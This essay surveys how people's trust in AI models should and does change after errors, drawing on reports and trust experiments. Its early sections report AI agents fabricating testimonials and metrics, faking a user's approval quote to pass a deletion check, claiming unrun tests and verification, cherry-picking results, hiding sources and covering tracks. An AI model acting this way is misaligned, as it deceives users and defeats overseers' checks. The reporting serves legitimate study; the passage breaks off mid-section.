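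AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes invented sources in emails that AI agents wrote. Claude Opus claimed that "many teachers are already using" what it was promoting, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 included fictional testimonials. One agent also made up engagement numbers. Its written reasoning mentioned only "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance", which gives a reason to include such numbers but no source for them.

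An agent can also fabricate a quotation to pass an approval check. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a deletion that required the user's explicit approval. Fable 5.1 passed the check with a quotation that began "Bypass limit for deletes please", which the user had never written. The card also mentions an approval message from the user, so the model may have invented only the wording. Anthropic found the case through software that monitors its internal use of its models.

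### Tests that never ran

The June system card describes in more detail a result that the model reported but never obtained. Claude was helping an Anthropic employee test a new feature for storing credentials and write up any bugs. Claude suspected that the feature might confuse two credentials with the same name if they were in different vaults. It opened a test session but did nothing in it. Claude then wrote that the system's choice between the two was "indeterminate", and that one customer's requests could go through with another customer's credentials.

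The user later asked whether there was any proof. Claude looked up the test session and found that it contained "zero events". This shows that the test never ran, though the bug Claude suspected could still exist. Anthropic doesn't report whether anyone checked the other findings in the write-up.

In another session, Claude rebuilt a program that produces a revenue report. It checked the program in several ways without running it. Claude skipped the real run that the task also required, but told the user that the program was "verified end-to-end". The program failed immediately when the user ran it.

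Claude's message also listed checks that Claude had actually carried out. A user who followed the maxim "false in one thing, false in all things" would have rejected those accurate statements too. But accepting them would not have helped much, because none of the checks could detect the fault.

In a third session, one false report was a better guide to the rest of the work. Claude was monitoring a new software release and reported that it looked healthy, with no increase in errors. It had searched for only one type of error, while 77,000 others accumulated under different names. Claude then underestimated the number of affected requests by a factor of about 20. It also blamed the release for an alert that had gone off three and a half minutes before the release began. By Claude's own count, this was the third real mistake that the user had uncovered by doubting it in the same review.

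Unlike the doctor's model, Claude had real data in this case, but it looked at only a small part and reported on the whole. Anthropic chose its examples partly for their severity, which favors sessions with several mistakes, so they can't be used to estimate how often one false report signals others.

Overclaiming occurs in typical sessions as well as the worst ones. Anthropic also published a few sessions that scored near the median for the value of the work. In one of these, Claude successfully ran a script that translated test prompts, then changed the code and described the new version as "verified by tonight's run", although that run had tested an earlier version.

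### Research results that looked better than they were

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report a case where researchers checked everything. Their organization, Epoch AI, asked Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a new method for the later stages of training a language model. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips and a strong existing method to beat. Epoch AI compared their results with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a human-designed method that neither model had seen.

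Fable 5's method produced no improvement. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment, but only 15% after the researchers accounted for its slower training and excluded improvements that broke the task's rules.

Both models had made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs. Scores vary by chance from run to run, so the best of several scores usually overstates how well the method works. If a new method scores the same on average as the old one, and its scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will typically beat the old method's average by about 1.5 points.

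The researchers found this by comparing the write-ups with the transcripts of the models' work. Fable 5 had described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (checkpoints are versions of a model saved during training). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing and for some of the measures, while Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both write-ups also presented methods as new when the models' reasoning showed that the methods came from existing work.

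Owen and Bye note that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue". The training runs took place and produced the scores, so most of this was not fabrication in the strict sense. The omissions still misled readers, and the researchers had to check every result, which was reasonable because the same incentive to report success applied to all of them. The check confirmed some of Sol's improvement.

Epoch AI later gave the task to GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra achieved the highest score with a method based on part of SDPO, but its write-up never mentioned SDPO. The transcript showed that the model had searched the starting code for "SDPO". The write-up was misleading about the method's origin, but the improvement was real.

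### From cases to rates

A documented case shows that a failure is possible and what it looks like. Someone who has read about the revenue report knows to ask which run supports a claim that a program was "verified". But like the published screenshots discussed earlier, one case can't show how often the failure happens or how well the model works when nothing is missing.

Even a comparison between models can mislead if it rests on a few examples. AI Digest reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote seven emails, all truthful, while some other agents sent dozens. If the emails were independent, seven without a fabrication would rule out only fabrication rates above about 35%, with 95% confidence. GPT-5 also sent only seven, and some contained made-up endorsements.

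The two system cards report rates for larger samples. All the figures below are for Mythos 5, except the last, which is for Mythos 5.1:

| Situation | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt requires a tool that the model doesn't have | Inventing the tool's output | 13% of 500 prompts |
| The prompt refers to something missing | Inventing the missing material | 18% of 500 prompts |
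| Everyday work at Anthropic | Reporting work as done or verified when it wasn't | 16 of 886 uses (1.8%) |
| Everyday work at Anthropic | Inventing key details | 3 of 886 uses (0.3%) |
| Training tasks | A final report that contradicts what the model did | 0.18% of attempts |

The rate of invented tool output in the test without tools was about seven times the rate of false reports of finished work in everyday use, where the model usually had working tools. This fits the idea that models fabricate mainly when something is missing, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Anthropic built the test from prompts on which an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had fabricated, so the prompts are harder than ordinary ones and make Opus 4.6 look especially bad. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that Opus 4.6 fabricated 74% of the time on this kind of prompt.

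The everyday figures may be too low. Anthropic used Claude to search the transcripts for clear problems, and Claude could have missed false reports that nothing in the transcript exposed. With only three cases of invented details, the 95% confidence interval for their rate runs from about 0.1% to 1%. The classifier behind the figure for training tasks will also miss some false reports, because it flags only clear-cut contradictions. On a shared set of tasks, it flagged 0.59% of Opus 4.6's attempts, which suggests newer models do this less often.

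Even when the rate of fabrication per output is low, a user can still receive a fabrication during a long session. Anthropic's monitoring software detected Mythos 5 circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single model outputs). A long session can contain hundreds of completions, and the session with the faulty release ran to at least 482 turns. One output containing a fabrication in a session of 500 is a rate of 0.2%.

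### Missing inputs and available ones

The system card also allows a comparison across models on the two tests with missing inputs:

| Model | Invented a tool's output | Invented missing material |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11% | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 13% | 18% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 15% | 6% |

Mythos Preview had the highest rate on one test and the lowest on the other. Its 15% is consistent with the 84.8% of responses without such hallucinations in the summary discussed earlier, which makes that figure more credible. Four models are too few to establish how closely the two failures are related, but a model's rate on one clearly doesn't reliably predict its rate on the other. A model that invents the contents of a missing attachment may still be quite good at admitting that it can't run code.

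Fabrication is an even poorer guide to how these models handle material they do have. Mythos 5 fabricated at least twice as often as Opus 4.8 on both tests, yet the two did about equally well on questions that required tracing a program's logic through several files, and Mythos 5 missed only one. Both also noticed the problem every time Anthropic gave them a flawed dataset or faulty analysis code, although Mythos 5 was less explicit about how serious the problems were. Anthropic describes these tests as fairly simple, and they can't reveal a small difference between two models that both score almost perfectly.

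Anthropic links Mythos 5's fabrications to the model's greater tendency to attempt an answer. On factual questions answered from memory, Mythos 5 gave more correct answers than the Opus models, but it also gave more wrong answers than Opus 4.8 on three of the four question sets. A tendency to attempt answers can therefore make a model more useful when it has the knowledge and more likely to fabricate when something it needs is missing. The tests covered only memory, so they don't show whether the same trade-off applies to reading documents.

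Having the data doesn't guarantee an accurate report either. In another test, Anthropic asked models to summarize a transcript of coding work with clear signs of failure, such as failed tests. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), an article about the system card, reports that 4.6% of the new model's summaries were dishonest, compared with 65.2% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Anthropic had picked transcripts in which the original model misled the user, so both rates are probably higher than in ordinary work. For Sonnet 4.6, at least, confirming that the data was uploaded would be little reason to trust a summary.

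The June system card also reports evidence from the model's activations that Mythos 5 sometimes "knowingly" fabricates the content of missing inputs, which bears on the comparison between fabrication and lying. The card's analysis of activations relied mainly on a tool that translates them into short descriptions, and Anthropic warns that this tool can itself hallucinate. If the finding is right, it resembles what Hong and Quan found with black images.

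### What a log can settle

The "zero events" in the test session settled a question that no amount of rereading Claude's report could have settled. The software that runs an agent's tools can record every request, when it ran and what it returned. To check a claim against such a log, a user can ask:

1. Is there an entry for the action? The credential test had none.
2. Did the action succeed? A request to open a file may have returned only an error message.
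3. Did it happen at the right time? The translation script ran before the final changes, so its run couldn't verify them.
4. Does the result support the claim? Claude's search during the software release was real, but it covered only one type of error.

In the doctor's case, the archive's log would show whether the agent fetched last year's X-ray before describing the change. The hospital could also check every report from the past year against the log to find those the agent wrote without fetching the earlier X-ray. It would then know how often the agent fabricated a comparison and which other reports someone needs to redo.

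The log has to come from the software, not the model's own text. Earlier Claude models wrote imitation tool results, which a user could mistake for a log. The agent also shouldn't be able to edit the log. Anthropic's monitoring found rare instances of Mythos 5 "covering its tracks" after improvised workarounds.

Asking an agent what it did is easier than checking a log of what it opened, but less reliable. Anthropic tested this with tasks in which models could come across leaked answers. When asked afterwards whether they had seen the leaked material, the models admitted it in the vast majority of cases. But even when its instructions said to report leaks, Mythos 5 failed to do so in around 25% of the episodes in which it had seen one.

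The user still needs a swap test to check that the model used a file, which is easier with documents than with X-rays. For example, a doctor could change one value in a copy of a patient's blood test results and ask for a new summary in a fresh session. If the summary still gives the old value, the model did not get it from the document.

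## How distrust spread in older automation experiments

Logs and swap tests can help the doctor work out how much trust the model deserves, but how much trust people actually withdraw after an error is a question for psychology. Researchers were studying it with pumps, cockpit gauges and navigation aids long before language models could process X-rays. Much of their work is about whether distrust stays with the part of a machine that failed or spreads to parts that still work.

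### How well trust fits a machine

In their 2004 review of the early research, Lee and See describe the fit between trust and a machine's capabilities in terms of calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration is whether the level of trust matches what the machine can do. Resolution is how precisely a person's trust reflects differences in capability. It is poor when large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust.

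Suppose the doctor's model is right about broken ribs 90% of the time and about partly collapsed lungs 60% of the time, and the doctor asks about each equally often. If the doctor is 75% confident in every answer, that confidence is well calibrated on average but has no resolution, so the doctor trusts the model too little on ribs and too much on lungs.

Lee and See distinguish functional specificity from temporal specificity. With high functional specificity, discussed above, people trust each of the machine's functions separately, such as reading an attached X-ray and noticing that one is missing. With high temporal specificity, trust follows changes in capability from moment to moment. The doctor would be warier of the model's descriptions during a network fault, relax once technicians had fixed it, and reassess them when the developer released a new version. With low temporal specificity,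 trust lags behind such changes, so people's reliance reflects what the machine used to be able to do.

Distrust that spreads is not always a mistake, because trust can become better calibrated without becoming more specific. Suppose the doctor was 95% confident in the model's readings of attached X-rays, which were actually 87% accurate. If the fabrication leads the doctor to lower their confidence in all the model's outputs by eight percentage points, their trust in those readings is now exactly right, but only by luck.

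Lee and See also separate three grounds for trust: what the machine does (performance), how it works (process) and why its designers built it (purpose). In an experiment by John Lee and Neville Moray, changes in how well a simulated plant ran mostly affected people's ratings of its performance. The presence of a fault had its largest effect on their ratings of its process. A fabrication might affect the doctor similarly, because it leaves the number of correct readings unchanged but gives the doctor a reason to wonder how the model produced them.

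### The pasteurization plant

The best-known evidence on how distrust spreads comes from Muir and Moray (1996), *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, in which people ran a simulated milk pasteurization plant. Lee (2020) rebuilt the plant to repeat the experiment and describes it in detail in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*.

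Raw milk enters a vat, and a pump sends it through a heater to a three-way valve. In Lee's version, milk between 70 and 85°C goes on to the output vat. Hotter milk burns and is wasted, and cooler milk returns to the start. The operator tries to pasteurize as much milk as possible without letting the first vat run empty, and can either set the pump's rate by hand or leave it to an automatic controller.

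The pump has two functions that can fail separately. Its control function delivers the flow the operator requests, and its display function reports the flow. Each could be accurate, wrong by a constant amount or wrong by a random amount, which gives nine combinations. In Lee's version, the constant error was 10%. The operators, six male engineering students in the original study, rated how much they trusted the pump, its responses and its display.

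Trust was highest when the pump had no errors, lower with constant errors and lowest with random ones, for both control and display errors. Any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even one that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Distrust in one function of a component also reduced trust in its other function, but the distrust did not spread to an independent automatic component in the same plant, or to other systems.

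The spread of distrust within the pump is understandable, because operators learn about the pump's control largely through its display. If an operator requests 20 liters a second and the display shows 22, either the pump is running too fast or the display is wrong. The operator needs other evidence, such as the level in the vat, to tell which.

Six people is a very small sample, but Lee and Moray also found, in experiments published in 1992 and 1994, that distrust did not spread. One of the three subsystems in their pasteurization plant sometimes failed, and trust in the other two did not depend on the faulty one.

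### What the replication tested

The online replication database FORRT lists one replication of Muir and Moray's study, *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021), and records it as failed. The finding that failed to replicate was about how trust develops. In the original study, the best predictor of overall trust was at first faith that the pump would cope with future situations, then the pump's dependability, and finally its predictability. In the replication, dependability was the best predictor throughout.

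The replication could not test whether distrust stays within one component, because participants rated only their trust in the pump. Lee explains that the new questionnaire left out the three-way valve because the original study had found no significant effect on trust in it. The recorded failure to replicate is therefore not evidence against Muir and Moray's result about independent components.

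Lee analyzed results from nine men in the first experiment. Random display errors lowered their overall trust in the pump from 83 to 75 out of 100, but their separate ratings of its control and display did not differ significantly between conditions. Most participants noticed that something was wrong but could not tell control errors from display errors, so they could hardly have limited their distrust to the faulty part. In a later experiment with engineering students, random display errors lowered trust in both the pump's display and its control, the kind of spread that Muir and Moray reported. Control errors did not lower trust in the display.

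### When one faulty aid affects the others

Research on aircraft instruments produced different results. In *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids*, Keller and Rice (2009) contrasted component-specific trust, where people lower their trust only in the part that failed, with system-wide trust, where they lower it in every part.

Winter, Rice and Reid, in *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust*, summarize Keller and Rice's experiment and two that followed. Keller and Rice's participants flew a simulated unmanned aircraft while checking two gauges, each with its own automated aid. The aids were 100%, 85% or 75% reliable, and an unreliable aid reduced trust in its reliable neighbor. Rice and Geels (2010) used four gauges, with one imperfect aid and three perfect ones, and the effect persisted even when participants were told each aid's true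 reliability. Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark (2013) used eight gauges. A single 70% reliable aid still affected trust in the rest, more strongly when it raised false alarms than when it missed real problems.

Winter and colleagues then asked 98 people in Europe to imagine being passengers on a four-hour flight. Some also imagined that the oxygen masks dropped by mistake and that the pilot explained the automation had failed. Everyone then rated their trust in the automation behind the masks, the autopilot, the wing flaps, the landing gear and the seat video screen. Those who had imagined the failure gave lower ratings overall, and in most cases trust in the other devices fell nearly as much as trust in the masks.

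The researchers consider this partly illogical, because the devices are independent. But a passenger can't observe the autopilot and may reasonably suspect that an airline that neglects its oxygen masks neglects other equipment too. If the same crew maintains separate devices, their faults would be somewhat correlated. The survey measured reactions to an imagined event and doesn't show how the same people would respond after years of uneventful flights.

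### A failure that raised trust

One faulty part doesn't always lower trust in the others. Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022), in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, had 82 students adjust the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home. The students could move the sliders themselves or let a voice assistant do it. One group had a single assistant for all four rooms, while the other had a separate assistant for each room, with its own name and voice. Everything worked for the first 12 rounds. For the next 48, the living room lights worked only 60% of the time, while the lights in the other rooms always worked.

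| Assistants | Room | Trust before the faults (out of 100) | Trust after the faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Living room (faulty) | 47 | 21 |
| One | Other three rooms, average | 46 | 65 |
| Four | Living room (faulty) | 45 | 24 |
| Four | Other three rooms, average | 45 | 42 |

With four assistants, only trust in the living room lights changed significantly. With one assistant, trust in the rooms with working lights rose by about 19 points. Lopez and colleagues still count this as system-wide trust, because one part's failure coincided with changes in trust in the others. They also consider the simpler explanation that people may just have been correcting their earlier ratings, which were in the 40s and much too low for lights that never failed. But the group with four assistants saw equally reliable lights and didn't raise its ratings, so correction can't fully explain the rise.

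The single assistant's failures in the living room may have made the other rooms look better by comparison. A fabrication made without an X-ray is no evidence that a model is good when it has one, but a doctor could draw that conclusion from a similar comparison.

The number of assistants also had no significant effect on how often people used the automation. People used it less in the living room and more elsewhere, whichever version they had. A design that keeps distrust in one place may therefore do less to change people's behavior.

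### Conditions that favor spread or containment

Differences between the studies may explain why distrust spread in some and not in others. Lopez and Pak's 2020 review, *Does One Bad Machine Spoil the Bunch?*, compared experiments on machines with several automated parts. Drawing on that review, Lopez and colleagues note that studies finding system-wide trust tended to give people little freedom in how they used the automation. Participants often worked under time pressure, on a difficult main task or with a second task to do. They may have had to accept or reject the automation as a whole because they had no time to judge each part.

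Experience may matter too. Most of these studies recruited students who used the system briefly. The only three that ran over several days are among the few that found component-specific trust.

Making the parts easier to tell apart has had mixed success. Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016) gave people feedback on each component's performance. The feedback kept people from trusting every component equally, but the unreliable one still lowered trust in the rest. Kluck and colleagues (2018) gave four drones different colors, wing shapes and sizes, but distrust still spread. Separate voices worked in the smart home, perhaps because people treated them as separate agents. But the smart home task was also easy and unhurried, and no one has varied all these factors one at a time, so it is hard to be sure why the voices worked.

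By these standards, a doctor on a busy night shift who has just started using the model is likely to let distrust spread to its real readings, because the model has one name and one text box, and its fabricated readings look like its real ones. A doctor who has used it for months, with time to check its readings against the X-rays, is more likely to distrust only the readings it gives when an image is missing.

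Distrust does practical harm when it spreads to parts that are sound. Lopez and colleagues report that in a flight simulation by Bean, Rice and Keller (2011), people who trusted or distrusted the aids as a group did worse with every aid, including the reliable ones. But spreading distrust can also be useful when a plant is safe only if all its parts work, because an operator is then right to stop using everything after one failure.

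### What makes the drop larger or smaller

Errors on easy tasks can reduce people's trust in a machine more than errors on difficult ones. In *Automation failures on tasks easily performed by operators undermine trust in automated aids*, Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) asked people to find targets on a screen with an automated aid. Some aids made mistakes only on difficult trials, while others also missed targets that were easy to see. People who had seen the aid miss easy targets trusted it less, disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, where they most needed help, and performed worse overall.

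A fabricated X-ray reading is an extreme case of failure at an easy task, since anyone can tell whether they are looking at an X-ray. When a person fails at an easy task, we can usually infer that they would do badly at harder ones. A radiologist who couldn't tell that the screen was blank would be a poor judge of subtle shadows. This inference is much less reliable for a model, because tasks that are easy for people may not be easy for the model. In the training experiments described earlier, researchers could change how often a model answered questions about blank images with little effect on its accuracy with real ones. The doctor is therefore likely to lose more trust in the model than the fabrication justifies.

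An explanation can reduce the drop in trust. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, had people look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs with the help of an automated aid. People at first expected the aid to be reliable. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even aids that outperformed them, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased trust and reliance even when the aid didn't deserve them. Lee and See describe a similar effect of gossip. False alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but gossip that understated the false alarm rate counteracted this.

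The doctor should therefore ask which facts an explanation accounts for. A failed upload explains why the X-ray was missing, but not why the model described it.

People may also judge a machine's errors more harshly than a person's. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported five experiments on forecasting tasks, such as predicting business students' performance from their applications. Participants chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had first seen the model make forecasts, including errors, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the person.

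Later work set limits on this result. The same three researchers found in 2018 that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Logg, Minson and Moore's *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019) found that people often followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person, although experienced forecasters were an exception and relied on the algorithm less. People are thus not averse to algorithms in general, and seeing errors seems to matter a good deal. All of these experiments concerned ordinary inaccuracy in uncertain forecasts, not invented data.

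People's confidence in their own ability also affects how they respond to errors. Lee and See describe a study of a car navigation aid in which errors reduced trust and reliance more in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one. A radiologist might similarly give up on the model sooner than a family doctor who has no other way to get a quick reading. That difference in reliance would be reasonable because the radiologist has a better alternative, but the model is no less accurate for the radiologist.

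### Timing and recovery

In the studies that Lee and See review, a fault had its largest effect on trust immediately, followed by a smaller effect that faded. Trust gradually recovered after a temporary fault, but with a permanent one it kept falling until people understood the fault and learned to work around it. For the doctor's model, the failed upload may be temporary, but the tendency to describe missing images will last until the developer changes it. Checking the upload log would be one way to work around that tendency.

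Early experience has a lasting effect on trust. People who started with an unreliable machine still trusted it less after it improved, and trust held up better when a machine started out reliable and then got worse. Counting successes and failures would not produce this pattern, because the same totals give the same estimate in any order. When a machine is changing, recent results should count for more than earlier ones.

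Distrust can also keep people from finding out that it is no longer warranted. The operators Muir and Moray studied used the automation when they trusted it and did the work by hand when they didn't. Someone who switches off an automatic pump can't see whether it has improved. The doctor could avoid this problem by continuing to compare the model's readings with a radiologist's, without letting the model's readings influence any patient's treatment. High trust can also let faults go unnoticed, because the more the operators trusted the automation, the less they monitored it.

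### One component or two

Muir and Moray's result doesn't settle how far distrust of the doctor's model should spread, because it is unclear whether answering with an image and answering without one are two functions of one component or the work of two independent components. The first description fits better as a prediction about people. Lopez and colleagues argue that users divide a system into parts by how complex its interface makes it appear, not by how many algorithms it contains. The doctor sees a single model that answers in a single style, so distrust will probably spread from its answer about the missing X-ray to its answers about the attached ones, as it spread from the pump's display to its control.

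The older experiments can't settle whether distrust ought to spread. Muir and Moray combined every kind of display error with every kind of control error, so the correlation between errors in the two functions was zero across the nine conditions. The operators who let distrust spread within the pump were wrong about that plant, although they had no way of knowing it. In the smart home experiment, the lights in the other rooms worked perfectly however badly the living room lights performed. In both cases, the researchers knew which parts were reliable because they had programmed them that way.

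Nobody chose the correlation between a vision-language model's behavior with and without images, so experiments on pumps and lights can't supply it.

The older experiments also treated an aid as reliable if it was usually right. An aid that judged its gauge correctly by luck would have counted as a success, so these studies cannot show whether a correct answer was grounded.

In the failed upload, the hospital's transfer software lost the file, and the model described an X-ray it didn't have. These are separate faults in separate programs. Repairing the transfer software would make missing X-rays rarer, but the model would still describe the next one that failed to arrive.

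## How people update on errors by today's AI models

The operators Muir and Moray studied had to judge one pump, whereas people can ask a language model almost any question and get an attempt at an answer. They have to guess how well it will do on most questions based on the few answers they have checked. Since about 2023, researchers have begun to measure those guesses and compare them with what the evidence justifies.

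### Generalizing from one answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, introduced the term "human generalization function" for how people use a model's answer to one question to predict how it will answer another. They asked people how likely an unnamed model was to get a question right, showed them its answer to a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 responses across 79 sets of questions on subjects such as law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

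For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimate, so the researchers trained a program to find pairs that would change people's minds. On random pairs, the program predicted a change 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. Both figures are probably too high because the program had learned mostly from pairs chosen to produce changes, but people's actual responses also showed a stronger reaction to errors. In one example, seeing a model correctly answer a basic question about color was unlikely to affect people's beliefs about a hard chemistry question, but seeing it answer incorrectly was more likely to affect them.

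These guesses matter because people give a model the work they expect it to do well. Vafa and colleagues scored eight models on how well each model's performance matched people's expectations. GPT-4 scored highest for users who would rely on a model whenever they thought it more likely right than wrong. It scored lowest, narrowly, for users who demanded 99% confidence, because its successes had made people too sure of it on other questions. A smaller model, Llama-2-70B, worked out a quantity in economics and then failed a basic arithmetic question. Those models are several generations old, so these failures are out of date.

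Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that some errors count for more than others because people project human difficulty onto AI. People therefore treat a failure at something easy for humans, or a success at something hard, as highly informative about the model's overall performance. Raux said people overreact to both in an interview with Zaino, *New research highlights the psychology and policy of AI and algorithms*. This account supports the earlier prediction that the doctor would overreact to a description of a missing X-ray.

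### Carry-over between tasks

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* reported in 2023 that people expect an AI agent's abilities to be highly correlated, even after they see evidence to the contrary. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured how strongly such expectations carry over from one task to the next. In the study, 240 people worked with a simulated AI assistant on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about pictures. The researchers scripted its answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Participants did ten rounds of each task, with the tasks in random order. In each round, they chose whether to accept the assistant's answer or give their own, saw the correct answer, and estimated the chance that the assistant would be right next time.

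People whose estimates were 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with estimates 3 to 4 points higher. They also adjusted for the new task, raising their estimates by 7 to 9 points more when they moved on to travel or pictures than to grammar.

Some of the 3 to 4 points may reflect general optimism, because a person who gives high ratings in one task will probably give them in another. The researchers' main analysis only partly adjusted for differences between people. A further check adjusted for how much people knew about AI and how much they liked to think, but not for their general tendency to trust automation. In the same data, each extra point on a five-point scale of that tendency went with a starting belief about 8 points higher. Optimism can't be the whole explanation, though, because the random order of the tasks determined how accurate the assistant was on each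 person's previous task. That accuracy also predicted the person's next starting belief when the researchers left earlier beliefs out of the analysis.

When a real model does well at one task, that is usually evidence that it will do well at another. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73, or 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation in ten benchmark scores across 156 language models. It can therefore be rational for users to carry over what they learn about a model from one task to the next. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as a departure from rationality because they assume a rational user would start afresh with each task.

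These correlations overstate what a user can learn if the user already knows roughly how good the model is. *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested 45 vision-language models on 13 tasks. Scores on different tasks had an average correlation of 0.66, which fell to 0.09 after controlling for each model's general ability. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* also cautions that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlation between benchmarks that cover a long period.

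By the formula given earlier, if a user is equally uncertain about two tasks, a 10-point change in their estimate for one should change their estimate for the other by 10 × ρ points. That is about 7 points if ρ is 0.68 and about 1 point if it is 0.09, although these correlations across models are only a rough stand-in for ρ, which describes one person's beliefs. The participants knew almost nothing about the assistant beforehand, so the higher figure suits them better, and their carry-over of 3 to 4 points may even have been too small. It misled them because the researchers had fixed the three accuracies in advance, which the participants could not have known.

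A doctor who has dozens of confirmed readings is closer to the low-carry-over case, since they learn less from a new failure about the model's general quality. But none of these correlations is between reading a picture and noticing that one is missing, so the doctor can't assume that 0.68 or 0.09 applies.

A better benchmark than a full reset would let the amount of trust that carries over vary with the tasks. *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018) found that people's trust in a robot transferred between tasks according to how similar and how difficult they thought the tasks were, and how well the robot had performed. A Bayesian model that related the tasks to one another predicted people's trust accurately, even for tasks and people not in its training data.

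People can also treat tasks differently because of how much harm a mistake would do. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students use an AI agent for five everyday tasks. Trust was lowest for writing and sending an email to a professor, at 3.1 out of 5, and the students strongly wanted the agent to ask before sending it. They were less wary when it checked which file to submit for a grade. That task had higher stakes, but they could verify the result. Pochampally and colleagues conclude that people set trust for each task rather than for the agent as a whole. This is compatible with carry-over, because someone can believe an agent is equally competent at two tasks and still supervise it more closely on the one they can't undo.

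### How far one error moves belief

Biswas and colleagues also compared people's changes of belief within a task with Bayes' rule. The right amount of change depends on how firmly a person held the original belief, so before each task they asked what people would believe if the assistant's next answer were right, and what they would believe if it were wrong. In the beta-binomial model, the gap between the two replies shows how many earlier answers the belief is worth:

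a + b = 1 / gap − 1

Suppose someone estimates that a model is right 70% of the time, and expects to raise that estimate to 73% after a correct answer or lower it to 63% after an error. The 10-point gap between 73% and 63% implies that the starting estimate carries as much weight as 9 earlier answers. After a real error, Bayes' rule would lower the estimate to 63%. On average, people moved only 52% as far as the rule requires, which would leave this person at about 66%.

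In the first round, people changed their minds less than they had predicted they would. They may learn slowly, or they may have exaggerated when answering a hypothetical question. Imprecise predictions also tend to make people look less responsive than they are. The strictest quality checks left only 3,430 changes of belief to analyze out of 7,200 rounds, though looser checks gave similar results.

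*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) measured reliance by how much people would pay to use an AI tool. In the study, 577 US adults saw the tool's attempts to draw ten diagrams from written descriptions. One, three or five of the attempts failed. People then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price instead of their bid, so the best strategy was to bid exactly what they thought the chance was worth.

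The third column below shows what someone would bid if they started with no opinion about the tool, updated by Bayes' rule, and wanted only to maximize their average winnings.

| Errors seen in ten attempts | Mean bid | Bid implied by Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.42 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.33 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

Four extra errors lowered the average bid by 6 cents, while the simple calculation implies a drop of 17 cents. People may have had good reasons to bid below the calculated amount in general, such as disliking risk or doubting that they could write a good description. They may also have already held opinions about AI that ten attempts could only partly change. But the small drop is consistent with what Biswas and colleagues found with stated beliefs.

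Anthis and colleagues expected errors on easy diagrams to lower people's bids more than errors on hard ones. People bid $0.23 after easy errors and $0.25 after hard ones, but after the researchers adjusted for other factors, the difference was about 1 cent and not statistically significant. This seems to conflict with Dreyfuss and Raux, and with the older experiment in which people lost trust in an aid that missed easy-to-see targets. It also conflicts with work by Papenmeier and colleagues, which Anthis and colleagues cite, in which people judged a model less accurate when it made mistakes on tasks labeled easy.

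The conflict is smaller than it looks. The result is uncertain enough to allow a difference of about 3 cents, which is as large as the effect of two extra errors. The easy and hard tasks were also fairly similar. The diagrams had three to seven boxes, and a person could have drawn any of them with some effort. On a questionnaire, people lowered their expectations of AI more after errors on easy tasks, so difficulty may affect what people say about a tool more than what they will pay for it. People who rarely read or watched anything about AI bid less after five errors on easy tasks than after five on hard ones, though this analysis was exploratory.

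Failing to notice that an X-ray is missing is much more extreme than misdrawing a three-box diagram, so the bids give little reason to think that a doctor would treat it as an ordinary error.

### Assistants that are always wrong

In the experiments on belief and bidding, people always found out whether the AI had been right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond when they don't find out. Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, each with two possible answers, and stated how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed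 with the participant.

The table shows how many participants adopted the model's answer in that final conversation. The first two experiments had 123 and 128 participants. The third had 420, but the table excludes those who saw only a one-line hint.

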